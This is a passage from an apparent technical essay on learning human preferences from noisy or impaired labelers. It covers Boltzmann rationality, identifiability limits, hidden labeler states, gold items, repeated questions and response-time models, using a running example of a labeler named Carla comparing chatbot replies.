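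His remedy is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in where they are unreliable. Suppose a second cook also dislikes walking but chooses more reliably where the light is good. The first cook's behaviour depends on distance and crowding, and the second's on distance and light. Distance is the only feature they have in common, so it must be the shared goal. This works only if the cooks' weaknesses differ, because if both were more reliable in the same places, exchanging the weights would still fit both equally well. Even when the remedy works, the scale of β remains unknown.

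Lerner considers it fair to assume that people share a goal when an experimenter gives them all the same clear objective, as in a game with a score. The assumption is less plausible for people choosing between chatbot replies. A single labeler's unimpaired and impaired states could be treated as different people with a shared goal, but only if her values stay the same in both.

This model is also difficult to use for impairment because β can differ between the options being compared. Suppose two routes have the same cost of 2, but a person's β is 2 on the familiar route and 0.5 on the unfamiliar one. The exponents are −4 and −1, so the model predicts that the person will take the unfamiliar route about 20 times as often. Low rationality should make the choice more random, but here it makes the cost of the unfamiliar route count for less. A labeler's condition applies to both replies in a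 comparison, so a lower β always moves the choice towards a coin toss.

The paper gives almost no experimental evidence. Lerner planned to use recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but reports that the experiments failed to produce results. One figure shows that the method recovered the weights of a simulated agent in a small grid world. The exchanged weights would have explained that agent's behaviour equally well, so the success must have depended on which weights were allowed or assumed to be likely before the test.

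### Assuming too much rationality

Nobody can learn β from ordinary choices alone, so anyone fitting such a model has to assume a value for it. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose an organiser thinks reply A is equally likely to be better than reply B by 1 or worse by 1. Each choice of A multiplies her odds in favour of A by $e^{\hat\beta}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the value she assumes for β. The table shows the probability she assigns to the truth after ten choices.

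| Labeler | Choices that match her values | Assuming β = 0.5 | Assuming β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired (β = 0.5) | 4 of 10 | 27% | 2% |
| Fit (β = 2) | 9 of 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |

An impaired labeler would do exactly this badly about 9% of the time. If the organiser assumes that labeler is fit, the organiser becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. Mistaking a fit labeler for an impaired one still leads the organiser to the right answer, with a little less confidence.

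Ghosal and colleagues prove more general versions of both points. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards for any assumed β. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Rescaling β matters in this example because the organiser had already fixed the gap at 1, so the values couldn't change to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues likewise used a fixed set of 1,000 possible rewards. The earlier result about rescaling β applies when the values can take any size and there is plenty of data. In that case, assuming a β of 2 for everyone instead of 0.5 makes the estimated values a quarter as large but keeps their order the same.

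But a change of scale can't correct a mistake about the ratio of β between states. Suppose Carla compares one pair of replies in the morning, when she is fit, and another in the evening, when she is impaired, and the gap is the same for both pairs. A model with a single β will estimate that the first gap is four times as large as the second. If an AI company mostly collects comparisons of its newest chatbot's replies in the evening, the improvements will look smaller than they are.

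### Calibration with known values

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by asking people to choose according to a reward the researchers already know. For chatbot replies, an organiser might tell Carla to subtract one point for every factual error. If she picks the reply with one fewer error 88% of the time, her β on this task is 2 per point. The organiser's choice of points sets the scale of β, which would otherwise be arbitrary.

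In simulations on small grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues used four calibration rewards with five questions for each. The resulting estimate of β worked about as well as the true value. When the simulated person was very unreliable, it worked much better than assuming β = 1.

The researchers also tested the method on seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations. They used slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people made few mistakes on those. The study supports estimating β when a task is hard for someone, but the sample was small and the study wasn't designed to change anyone's condition.

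A single calibration session would not be enough for a labeler who has good and bad spells. If Carla did it in the morning, the organiser would overestimate her evening β, which is more harmful than underestimating it. The organiser would have to repeat the calibration during the work, much as she would mix in gold items. She would also have to assume that tiredness affects judging tone as much as it affects counting errors. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to adopt an assigned reward can be difficult, and leave open how best to estimate β without one.

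Even a well-estimated β may describe someone's mistakes poorly. In the simulations with demonstrations, estimating β helped with people who were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not with those who systematically overestimated their chances, because no value of β described them well.

### Do people's choices get noisier as they go on?

Economists studied changes in β long before AI companies began collecting preferences. They call β *scale* and usually estimate it from surveys in which people choose between products or services. In their models, the value of an option is a weighted sum of features such as price and travel time, and they call the weights *tastes*. A lower scale means that factors outside the model, including carelessness, influence the choice more.

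In *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, Bradley and Daly analysed 2,929 choices by 234 people who compared train services with different fares, travel times, transfers and comfort. They let the scale vary with each choice's position in the survey but held tastes constant, which made the ratios identifiable. The last column of the table converts their estimates into the terms of Carla's example.

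| Position in the survey | Scale relative to choices 2 and 3 | A choice that people made 88% of the time at first |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 | 88% |
| 4–5 | 0.76 | 82% |
| 6–7 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 8–9 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 10–11 | 0.57 | 76% |
| 12–13 | 0.33 | 66% |
| 14 and later | 0.36 | 67% |

The table omits the first choice because one option was obviously better. Bradley and Daly interpret the decline as fatigue. Allowing for it in the model barely changed the value people placed on an hour of travel, from 11.60 guilders to 11.24. A model with separate tastes at every position didn't fit significantly better than one that changed only the scale, so the data look much like a falling β with stable values.

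The way the survey program chose pairs could also explain the decline. The program stopped once it could infer a person's complete ranking of nine options. This took only about 13 of the 36 possible pairs, so the program probably skipped those whose order it could already work out. The last pairs would then tend to be ones that the person found close, and average tastes predict such choices poorly. Bradley and Daly checked their method on simulated answers and found no decline, but they put those answers into the existing sequences of pairs, so the check would not have detected a problem with how the pairs were chosen.

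In their other case study, about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine options from best to worst, and their rankings got noisier towards the bottom. Letting the scale vary changed the estimated tastes as well. Having to change buses had mattered about 0.6 times as much as a 20% fare increase, but now mattered slightly more than the increase. Separate tastes for each rank fit significantly better still, so a change of scale wasn't enough, and people seem to have used different criteria for the best and worst options.

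*Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), a larger study that Daly later worked on, found much less evidence of fatigue. It analysed surveys of about 7,200 people in four countries, each of whom made between 8 and 16 choices in random order. The scale did not decline steadily in any survey, and in some it rose, as if people were getting better at the task. One sharp drop after the first question reflected a habit of picking the left-hand option at the start.

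The later study is stronger evidence about short surveys because it used many more people and several different designs. But a labeler may make hundreds of comparisons in a day, so sixteen choices about roads or trains can't rule out a decline over a full shift.

Hess and colleagues also found that people's tastes varied between questions, and suggested that some people were discovering what they wanted. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models something similar by keeping β fixed while a person's estimates of the values improve. A new labeler could therefore choose inconsistently because she doesn't know what she likes yet, even if her β matches an experienced labeler's.

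Complexity can also change the scale. Swait and Adamowicz (2001), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity, and Consumer Behavior*, measure the complexity of a choice by its entropy, which is highest when all the options are about equally attractive. Their model lets the noise depend on the entropy of the current choice and on the running total from earlier choices. The current entropy is a feature of the situation, but the running total could serve as a rough measure of how tired the person is.

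### Noisy people or people with related tastes?

Bradley and Daly knew where each choice came in the sequence, but the organiser often has no record that corresponds to a labeler's state. Many economists have tried to estimate hidden differences in scale between people. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that these attempts were misguided, because the choices identify only the product of scale and taste.

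Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain the problem with people buying efficient appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, for three reasons:

- They like financial incentives in general.
- They pay more attention to the features in the survey, so their scale is higher.
- Both of these are true to some extent.

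A dislike of borrowing would have the opposite effect, making people favour rebates over loans. If the researchers find a correlation of 0.3 between the two tastes, they can't determine how much of it comes from differences in scale and how much from related tastes. A model that allows only for differences in scale will attribute all of it to scale.

The same thing could happen with a labeler's hidden states. Suppose that in the evening Carla cares half as much about accuracy as she did in the morning, and a quarter as much about politeness. A model with one set of values and two levels of β would estimate that β was between 2 and 4 times higher in the morning, and would classify the evening as impaired. With enough data, comparing it with a model that lets her values differ between morning and evening could reveal the mistake. But if Carla cared a quarter as much about both, a drop in β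 and a change in values would give identical choice probabilities.

Hess and Rose say their argument doesn't apply when researchers tie scale to something they have measured, such as a feature of the person or the choice. But they warn that such a model can still mistake differences in taste for differences in scale. An organiser with timestamps could estimate how Carla's scale differs between morning and evening without inferring her states, but only by assuming that her tastes are the same at both times.

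## Can noisier choice be told from a change in what the person wants?

Lowering β toward zero weakens a preference but doesn't reverse it. Suppose Carla picks reply A over reply B 80% of the time when she is sober but only 30% of the time when she is drunk. If she still values A more when drunk, she would pick it at least half the time under any β of zero or above, or any mixture of such βs. Only a negative β could bring the rate down to 30%, which would mean that drinking makes her seek out the reply she likes less.

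Seven choices of B out of ten would be weak evidence of a reversal, because someone guessing would pick B at least that often 17% of the time. With 70 out of 100, the chance is about 1 in 25,000, so the organiser can be confident that the reversal is real, though its cause is harder to find.

### Three explanations of the same choices

Carla's log-odds of picking A are 1.39 when she is sober and −0.85 when she is drunk. A directional bias may be adding a fixed push towards B, perhaps because B is shorter and easier to read. Her values may have changed, so that she now likes B more. Or she may understand the question differently. If the instructions ask which reply is "better", she might take that to mean "more accurate" when she is sober and "more entertaining" when she is drunk, while her opinion of how accurate and entertaining each reply is stays the same.

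| Explanation | Log-odds of A when drunk (β = 1) | Picks A | What she wants when drunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional bias | 1.39 − 2.23 = −0.85 | 30% | A, by as much as before |
| Changed preference | New gap in value of −0.85 | 30% | B |
| Different question | B is more entertaining by 0.85 | 30% | Unknown, since she answered something else |

Many versions of the bias explanation also fit the same choices. Drinking could halve her β and add a push of −1.54, or reduce β to zero and add a push of −0.85. The choices therefore don't show whether she became noisier, or by how much.

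Adding more replies doesn't help if each reply $i$ can have its own bias $b_i$. The log-odds of picking $i$ over $j$ are then

$$(\beta v_i+b_i)-(\beta v_j+b_j),$$

which is what an unbiased person with values of $\beta v_i+b_i$ would produce. A bias for or against particular replies is mathematically the same thing as a change in values.

The organiser can rule out some biases by designing the task carefully. If B was always on the left, she can randomise the positions and see whether the reversal disappears. She can also ask separately which reply is more accurate and which is more entertaining. But a bias towards flattering replies produces the same choices as a taste for flattery, wherever the replies appear.

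### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce it. The argument assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

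Any behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because for each reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour. Carla's choices are therefore compatible with her loving A, hating A or not caring about it.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. Running any compatible pair produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the behaviour:

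- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at every moment, and she always makes the worst possible choice.

We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. Someone who pursues her goals with a few biases behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and acts against them, and describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs.

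In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include the details of each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so choosing one explanation requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

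This is the weakest step in the argument, but the conclusion mostly holds without it. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be about equally simple. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, are short, which seems a fair restriction.

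Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their framework to people whose behaviour has been overridden, for example by injecting them with a drug. The person may still be rational but now want something else, or she may want the same things as before but no longer act on them. It is also possible that her wants changed and she lost her rationality, but she happens to do what her new wants require. The behaviour rules out only the possibility that neither her wants nor her rationality changed. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it very unlikely that the person's real wants changed, but they base this on intuition about people, as their own argument says they must. The intuition is stronger for a forced injection than for a glass of wine that Carla chose to drink.

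### What a few assumptions can recover

People often agree about what someone wants and where she is being irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about this. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a few such assumptions help in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

The study simulated 12 people moving through small mazes in which some squares were worth reaching and others worth avoiding. One was an ideal planner, and five had biases such as being short-sighted or overconfident. The other six were the same six planners with random errors added. A neural network learned how each person planned, assuming the person planned the same way in every maze. One version was also told what the person wanted in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes. Another started from the assumption that people are close to rational.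 The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would get by pursuing what each method inferred the person wanted, averaged over all 12 people.

| Method | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 80% |
| Learn the biases, with known wants in some mazes | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting near rationality | 86% |
| Learn the biases with neither assumption | 3% |

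The last method failed to learn what people wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they would do. For the ideal planner, it predicted 72% of moves in rearranged mazes, while no other method got above 64%. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect this, and it means that judging a preference model by how well it predicts choices can be misleading.

Shah and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the successful methods than the table might suggest. Replacing the neural network with an exact planning model raised the score for the ideal planner from 86–89% to 98%, and they say the accuracy lost by using the network is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. But the exact model scored only 9% for the otherwise ideal planner who made random errors, so it works well only when its assumption about errors is roughly right.

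Impairment calls into question the assumption that a person always plans the same way, so the organiser would have to study the drunk Carla separately, for instance by telling her to pick the reply with fewer factual errors. If she does this as reliably as when she is sober, general confusion is a poor explanation for the reversal. If she keeps choosing the more entertaining reply, she probably has a bias or has forgotten the instructions. The test is imperfect because she might resist a bias when given a clear rule but give in to it when choosing freely.

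### A bias can be informative once it is known

Suppose the organiser has established that drinking gives Carla a directional bias, a push of −2.23 against the less entertaining reply. Carla is now drunk and compares two new replies, D and E, of which E is more entertaining. The organiser thinks she is equally likely to prefer D or E, and that either preference would be as strong as her preference for A over B. She picks E seven times out of ten.

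If the organiser ignores the bias and assumes that Carla picks the reply she prefers 80% of the time, the organiser will put the probability that Carla prefers D at 0.4%. But with the bias, Carla would pick D 30% of the time if she preferred it and less than 3% of the time if she didn't. Her three choices of D are then strong evidence that she prefers it, and the probability is 99%. The organiser would need only a rough estimate of the bias, since assuming a push of −1.61 would still give 95%.

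Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same pattern in simulations. They tried eight kinds of irrationality and measured how much an observer could learn about a person's goals. Wrongly treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better.

When the observer knew the bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds could reveal more about what a person wanted than perfect rationality did. In one simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged much the same way, whatever they wanted, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed, so the observer learned roughly half of what there was to know. Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly consistent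 person always picks the better reply, whether it is slightly better or far better, while a noisy person picks it more often when the gap is larger.

These results seem to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a Boltzmann model often worked well for biased people. This may be because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, whereas Ghosal and colleagues estimated it. If the organiser took Carla's sober values as given and estimated β from her drunk choices, the best non-negative value would be zero. The organiser would then ignore those choices, which is safer than misreading them but loses the information they contain.

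All this assumes that the organiser knows the bias. She could have measured the push of −2.23 only by assuming that Carla's sober choices showed what Carla really wanted.

### One reward for both states

If nobody recorded when Carla was drunk, a company would fit one reward function to all her choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the resulting choice probability as an average over states. If state $s$ occurs with probability $w_s$ and gives reply A a reward of $r_s(A)$, then

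$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sum_s w_s\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_s(A)-r_s(B))}}.$$

Each state follows the Boltzmann curve, but the average generally doesn't, as with the unrecorded changes in β described earlier. Suppose Carla is drunk half the time, and there is a third reply, C.

| Pair | Sober | Drunk | All choices | Best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 30% | 55% | 53% |
| B over C | 80% | 30% | 55% | 53% |
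| A over C | 94% | 16% | 55% | 57% |

Log-odds add under a single reward, so the first two rows of the fourth column would require 60% in the third row. The actual figure is 55%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a single reward fits only if each reply can be given one positive score so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two scores. Otherwise, with enough data, training finds the reward whose predictions are closest to the real probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts data from another. The last column shows the result when all three pairs are equally common.

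*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this reward ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats another. The result holds for any hidden influence on choices, including irrationality and preferences that depend on the day of the week.

A Borda count depends on which other replies are in the comparison. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people, which works just as well for one person with two equally common states:

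| Reply | Value when sober | Value when drunk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose X and Y are equally common. If Z makes up 2% of the replies, the fitted reward ranks Y above X. If Z makes up 4%, it ranks X above Y, although Carla's values haven't changed. When all three replies are equally common, halving β in both states also reverses the order of X and Y. For a labeler who never changes, halving β wouldn't change the ranking.

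Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can learn the average value in the last column from anonymous choices, though it might seem a fairer target. They can improve the estimate if each comparison is paired with another by the same type of person, which for Carla would mean another made in the same state. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of labeler requires rankings of at least three replies. If Carla ranked three replies at once, she would at least be in the same state for all of them.

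Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible values for each reply instead of a single number. Their method detected a hidden influence in a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In Carla's case, it might show that the value of Y depends on something unrecorded, but it couldn't show whether to believe the 1 or the 9.

### Why should the sober judgment count?

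For preferences, the organiser has no gold items to show which state is more accurate, so they need some other reason to prefer one state to the other. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this difficulty to David Hume's point that facts about what is don't by themselves tell us what ought to be.

She could ask Carla the next day whether she stands by her choices, which is a good way to catch slips and misreadings. But if Carla is sober when she answers, the test assumes that her sober judgment should decide. When drunk, Carla might reject her sober choices just as firmly. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

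Pain is a hard case for judging what someone said by whether they later endorse it. Suppose a man with a kidney stone says the pain is unbearable and begs for a stronger painkiller. A week later he says he was making a fuss. He is calmer now, but he is relying on memory. He knew better at the time how much it hurt, so his earlier report should count for more on that question.

Carla could instead give instructions in advance, such as to ignore anything she chooses after two drinks. Because she would commit before seeing the choices, she couldn't keep only the ones that suited her. But she might praise her employer's chatbot when sober because she is worried about her job, and admit after two drinks that she finds it patronising. Her instructions would then discard her honest opinion. Advance instructions can also be unreliable about pain, since a patient who refuses painkillers beforehand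 may never have felt pain like it.

The organiser could also trust whichever preference is more stable across occasions, which would keep her from giving too much weight to one strange evening. This hardly helps in Carla's case, because two sober choices between A and B agree 68% of the time and two drunk ones agree 58% of the time. Stability can also be misleading. Carla's flattery may be stable because she always has the same employer, and her candour may be just as stable whenever she drinks. The man with the kidney stone wants strong painkillers only on the few days of his life when he needs them.

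If Carla predicts that she will disown her drunk choices, does disown them the next day, and contradicts herself from one drunken evening to the next, the organiser has good reason to discard those choices. When these criteria conflict, the organiser should decide based on what the labels are for. A report of pain is about the person's present condition, so the ill man is the right person to ask. A comparison of chatbot replies is usually meant to help other people on other days, so the judgment Carla would make when sober and unafraid is a better guide. If she flatters her employer when sober, the organiser would do better to make her sober answers anonymous than to rely on her drunk ones.

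## What evidence besides the labels can reveal a labeler's state?

An organiser who expects labelers to have bad spells can prepare by mixing in items with known answers, asking some questions twice, shuffling the items, and recording how long each answer takes or what the labeler does on screen. She can also ask labelers how they feel.

### How many gold items are enough?

Gold items remove the most ambiguity because they show whether Carla's answers are right. They also show which of her states is the impaired one, and other labelers' mistakes don't affect this evidence. The organiser must assume that the gold items are as hard as the others and that Carla can't recognise them. If she can, she may answer them carefully and guess on the rest.

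Suppose the organiser wants to flag a fit labeler no more than 5% of the time and catch an impaired one at least 80% of the time. The table shows how many items she needs from a single spell, first by a common approximation and then by an exact calculation. Ben, the reference labeler from earlier, is right 80% of the time (a margin of 0.6).

| What the organiser has to tell apart | Approximate | Exact |
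|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 90% and 50%, from gold items | 6 | 8 |
| Accuracy of 90% and 70%, from gold items | 20 | 25 |
| Accuracy of 90% and 50%, from agreement with Ben | 23 | 28 |

The rule is to flag Carla if she gets three or more of the eight gold items wrong. A fit labeler gets that many wrong 4% of the time, and a labeler who is guessing does so 86% of the time.

If one item in ten is gold, detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% takes a spell of 200 to 250 items. The CIFAR-10H workers labeled only 200 photographs each, so a worker would have had to be impaired for the whole session for the drop to be detectable. A 20-item spell would contain only two gold items, and someone guessing between two labels would get both wrong only a quarter of the time.

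Repeated checks also add false alarms. A labeler who does 1,000 items answers 100 gold items at this rate, enough for 12 separate checks of eight items each. A labeler who was never impaired would have a 37% chance of failing at least one.

### Spending gold items early or spreading them out

An organiser with few gold items can use them all at the start or save some for later. *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* (Jung and Lease, 2015) compared the two approaches on 49 workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. The workers gave 134 judgments each on average, and experts had already judged the same pages. A model predicted whether each worker's next judgment would be right. It always learned from the first ten answers, and the remaining gold items came either straight afterwards or at regular intervals.

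| Gold items per worker | All at the start | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| 60 | 75.2% | 75.9% |

Spreading the gold items out raised the share of correct predictions when there were 15 or 20 of them, but made almost no difference when there were 25 or more. It helped most with workers whose pattern of right and wrong answers changed during the session, as we would expect if it works by catching changes. The number of gold items mattered much more than their position.

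Jung and Lease also used the answers they hadn't checked. Their model counted each one as partly right and partly wrong, based on a cautious estimate of the worker's recent accuracy, and gave it less weight the more time had passed since the last gold item. With 15 gold items spread out, this raised the share of correct predictions from 58.6% to 61.8%. The benefit was smaller for workers who were right about half the time, so the method would probably help least while Carla was guessing.

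The study measured predictions and did not test how well either approach finds a spell. For short spells, an organiser might do better to save some gold items and ask several in a row after a mistake. Eight would fit inside a 20-item spell, though Carla might notice the questions had changed.

### Attention checks

An attention check is a gold item so easy that anyone who reads it should get it right. In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) included one when they asked Mechanical Turk workers to read a passage and answer nine questions about it. Workers could answer the check from the wording of another question, without looking at the passage. Only 4 of the 63 submissions failed it, but the average score was 5.32 out of 9.

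The check showed that most people were reading the questions, but not whether they were too tired to understand the passage or just found it hard. This limitation may also explain why half of the CIFAR-10H workers with large declines passed their checks.

An easy check carries little information because impaired labelers usually pass it too. If fit labelers pass 99% of the time and impaired ones 90%, the organiser needs 29 checks from one spell to match the error rates above.

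### Asking the same question twice

Repeated items can reveal a labeler's state without an answer key. If Carla's mistakes are independent, she gives the same answer twice on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items when she is fit both times, and on 50% when she is guessing on either occasion. Twelve repeated items are enough to tell these two cases apart with the same error rates as before.

A mismatch doesn't show which of the two answers Carla gave during a bad spell, so the organiser needs several repeats from each period. The organiser also has to wait long enough for Carla to forget her first answer, because remembering it would make her look more reliable than she is.

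Repeating pairs of replies can show whether Carla's preferences are weaker in the evening because of her or because the replies are closer in quality. If she sees the morning's pairs again in the evening, the replies are the same, so any change must come from her.

Repeating items reveals inconsistency but not a stable bias. A tired radiologist who answers "no fracture" every time is perfectly consistent. When labelers compare two replies, swapping the replies' positions the second time would expose someone who always picks the one on the left, because she would choose a different reply, but it wouldn't expose someone who always picks the more flattering one.

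### Shuffling the items

Several of the hospital studies couldn't separate the effect of doctors' fatigue from the effect of difficult patients, because the mix of patients changed with the hour. When labelers see items in random order, any steady change over a session must come from the labeler or from chance.

Over short stretches, a labeler's accuracy still depends on how many hard items she happens to get. Suppose a fifth of the items are so hard that everyone guesses, and Carla is right on 90% of the others. Any 20 consecutive items will usually include between two and six hard ones, so her expected accuracy could range from 78% to 86% even if her state hasn't changed.

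Giving each labeler the items in a different order helps distinguish hard items from a labeler's bad afternoon. People make mistakes on a hard item whenever they see it, but if a labeler named Carla has a bad afternoon, her mistakes fall on whichever items she had that afternoon. If Carla and another labeler, Dan, both get worse at four o'clock while working on different items, the likely cause is something they share at that hour.

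*Tracing How Annotators Think*, a 2025 study by de Langis, Walker and colleagues, did this for preferences. In it, 300 people each compared ten pairs of chatbot replies, shown in random order and random positions. The study found no tendency to favour the first or second reply, but ten comparisons per person are too few to show much about fatigue.

When items are in random order, a shift in the labels over time shows that the labeler changed, but not why. She may have become tired or bored, got better at the task, or adopted a stricter standard.

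### How long a choice takes

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes response times as "essentially free to collect". They are informative because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this tendency to solve a basic problem with noisy choices. Suppose reply A seems better to Carla by 1 on 60% of occasions, and reply B seems better by 2 on the other 40%. She picks A 60% of the time, but A's average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so she values B more on average. The Boltzmann model rules this out by assuming symmetric noise. Without some such assumption, we can't tell from choice frequencies which reply she values more on average.

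In this example, Carla would choose B faster than A, because the gap is larger when B seems better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a simple condition on the times rules such cases out. If Carla has picked A at least as often as B within every possible time limit, then she values A at least as much as B on average. Here are two invented records of 100 choices:

| Choices made within | First record: A | First record: B | Second record: A | Second record: B |
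|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 seconds | 40 | 22 | 30 | 36 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In the first record, A is ahead at every limit shown. Assuming this also holds at the limits in between, Carla prefers A. In the second, the many quick choices of B could reflect a strong liking for it, and the organiser can't draw a conclusion from this condition.

The proof assumes only that people respond faster to a larger gap, without specifying how much faster. Impairment could break that assumption. If Carla grabs the more entertaining reply on impulse after two drinks, her quick choices will look like a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate this inference.

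Response times can also improve predictions of people's choices. If someone quickly chooses A over C but takes a long time to choose B over C, she probably prefers A to B. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested a version of this idea on two sets of choices between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of the held-out choices, while no standard method they tried exceeded 60% and 59%. The method assumes symmetric noise and needs people to make the same choice many times, which labelers rarely do.

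### Hasty or struggling?

For finding impairment, the most useful tool is probably the drift diffusion model, which researchers used in the rat experiment described earlier. Let $v$ be the average rate at which evidence for A builds up, and let $a$ be the threshold at which Carla decides. With a standard amount of noise, the log-odds of picking A and the average decision time are

$$\text{log-odds}=2av,\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av).$$

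As *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out, this reduces to the usual model of pairwise choice if we ignore the times. The table shows two ways that the rate at which Carla chooses A could fall from 88% to 62%. It assumes she takes 10 seconds to decide when she is fit.

| Condition | Rate of evidence | Threshold | Picks A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
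| Fit | 1 | 1 | 88% | 10 seconds |
| Hasty | 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.8 seconds |
| Struggling | 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 12.9 seconds |

The choices are the same in the last two rows, so on choices alone both would look like a fall in β from 2 to 0.5. The times easily distinguish the two rows, but they don't show why the evidence builds up slowly in the last one. Carla might be too tired to judge the replies well, or she might now like A only slightly more than B.

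Researchers who apply these models to language-model training mostly have other goals. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* presents a method for estimating the average preference of anonymous people with different preferences, using one choice and one response time from each. The previous section described a proof that anonymous choices alone can't provide this average. For Carla, the average would still mix her sober and drunk values.

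*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a model that assumes a fixed threshold, which a hasty labeler would violate. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of how strong a preference is. Any method that does this needs to guard against careless clicks, which are fast for reasons other than a strong preference.

When labelers judge chatbot replies, they spend most of the recorded time reading. The organiser would have to adjust for the length of the replies before treating a slow answer as a sign of difficulty.

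### What people do on screen

A log of clicks, scrolling and pauses can help distinguish someone who is working badly from someone who isn't really working. Rzeszotarski and Kittur collected such logs while Mechanical Turk workers picked out the nouns in lists of 40 words. A program used the logs to predict whether each of 185 submissions was at least 80% correct. It was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 63% for predicting that every submission would reach that threshold. The logs included which boxes people had clicked, and using that data is nearly the same as looking at their answers. Without it, the program was still right 78.3% of the time.

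But these predictions may reflect lasting differences between workers more than changes in a worker's state. Only 21 people produced the 185 submissions. When the program used the logs to predict exact scores, its results had a correlation of 0.33 with the real scores, and adding the worker's identity raised this to 0.89. Most of the variation was therefore between workers, and the study doesn't show that a log can reveal when a worker is doing worse than usual.

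The program also had to learn from scored work, and Rzeszotarski and Kittur found that about 37 scored submissions were enough for it to make better-than-chance predictions about the rest. An organiser who used such a program to detect impairment would have to assume that impaired people behave like the careless workers it learned from. But someone who is exhausted and still trying hard might scroll and pause like a careful worker.

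De Langis and colleagues recorded reading in more detail by blurring the text and revealing only the words under the mouse pointer. This let them follow each person through the prompt and both replies. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and in 54% of judgments they went back to something they had already read.

People who agreed with each other went back more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two replies more often and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. How much of the text people read did not differ significantly between the two groups.

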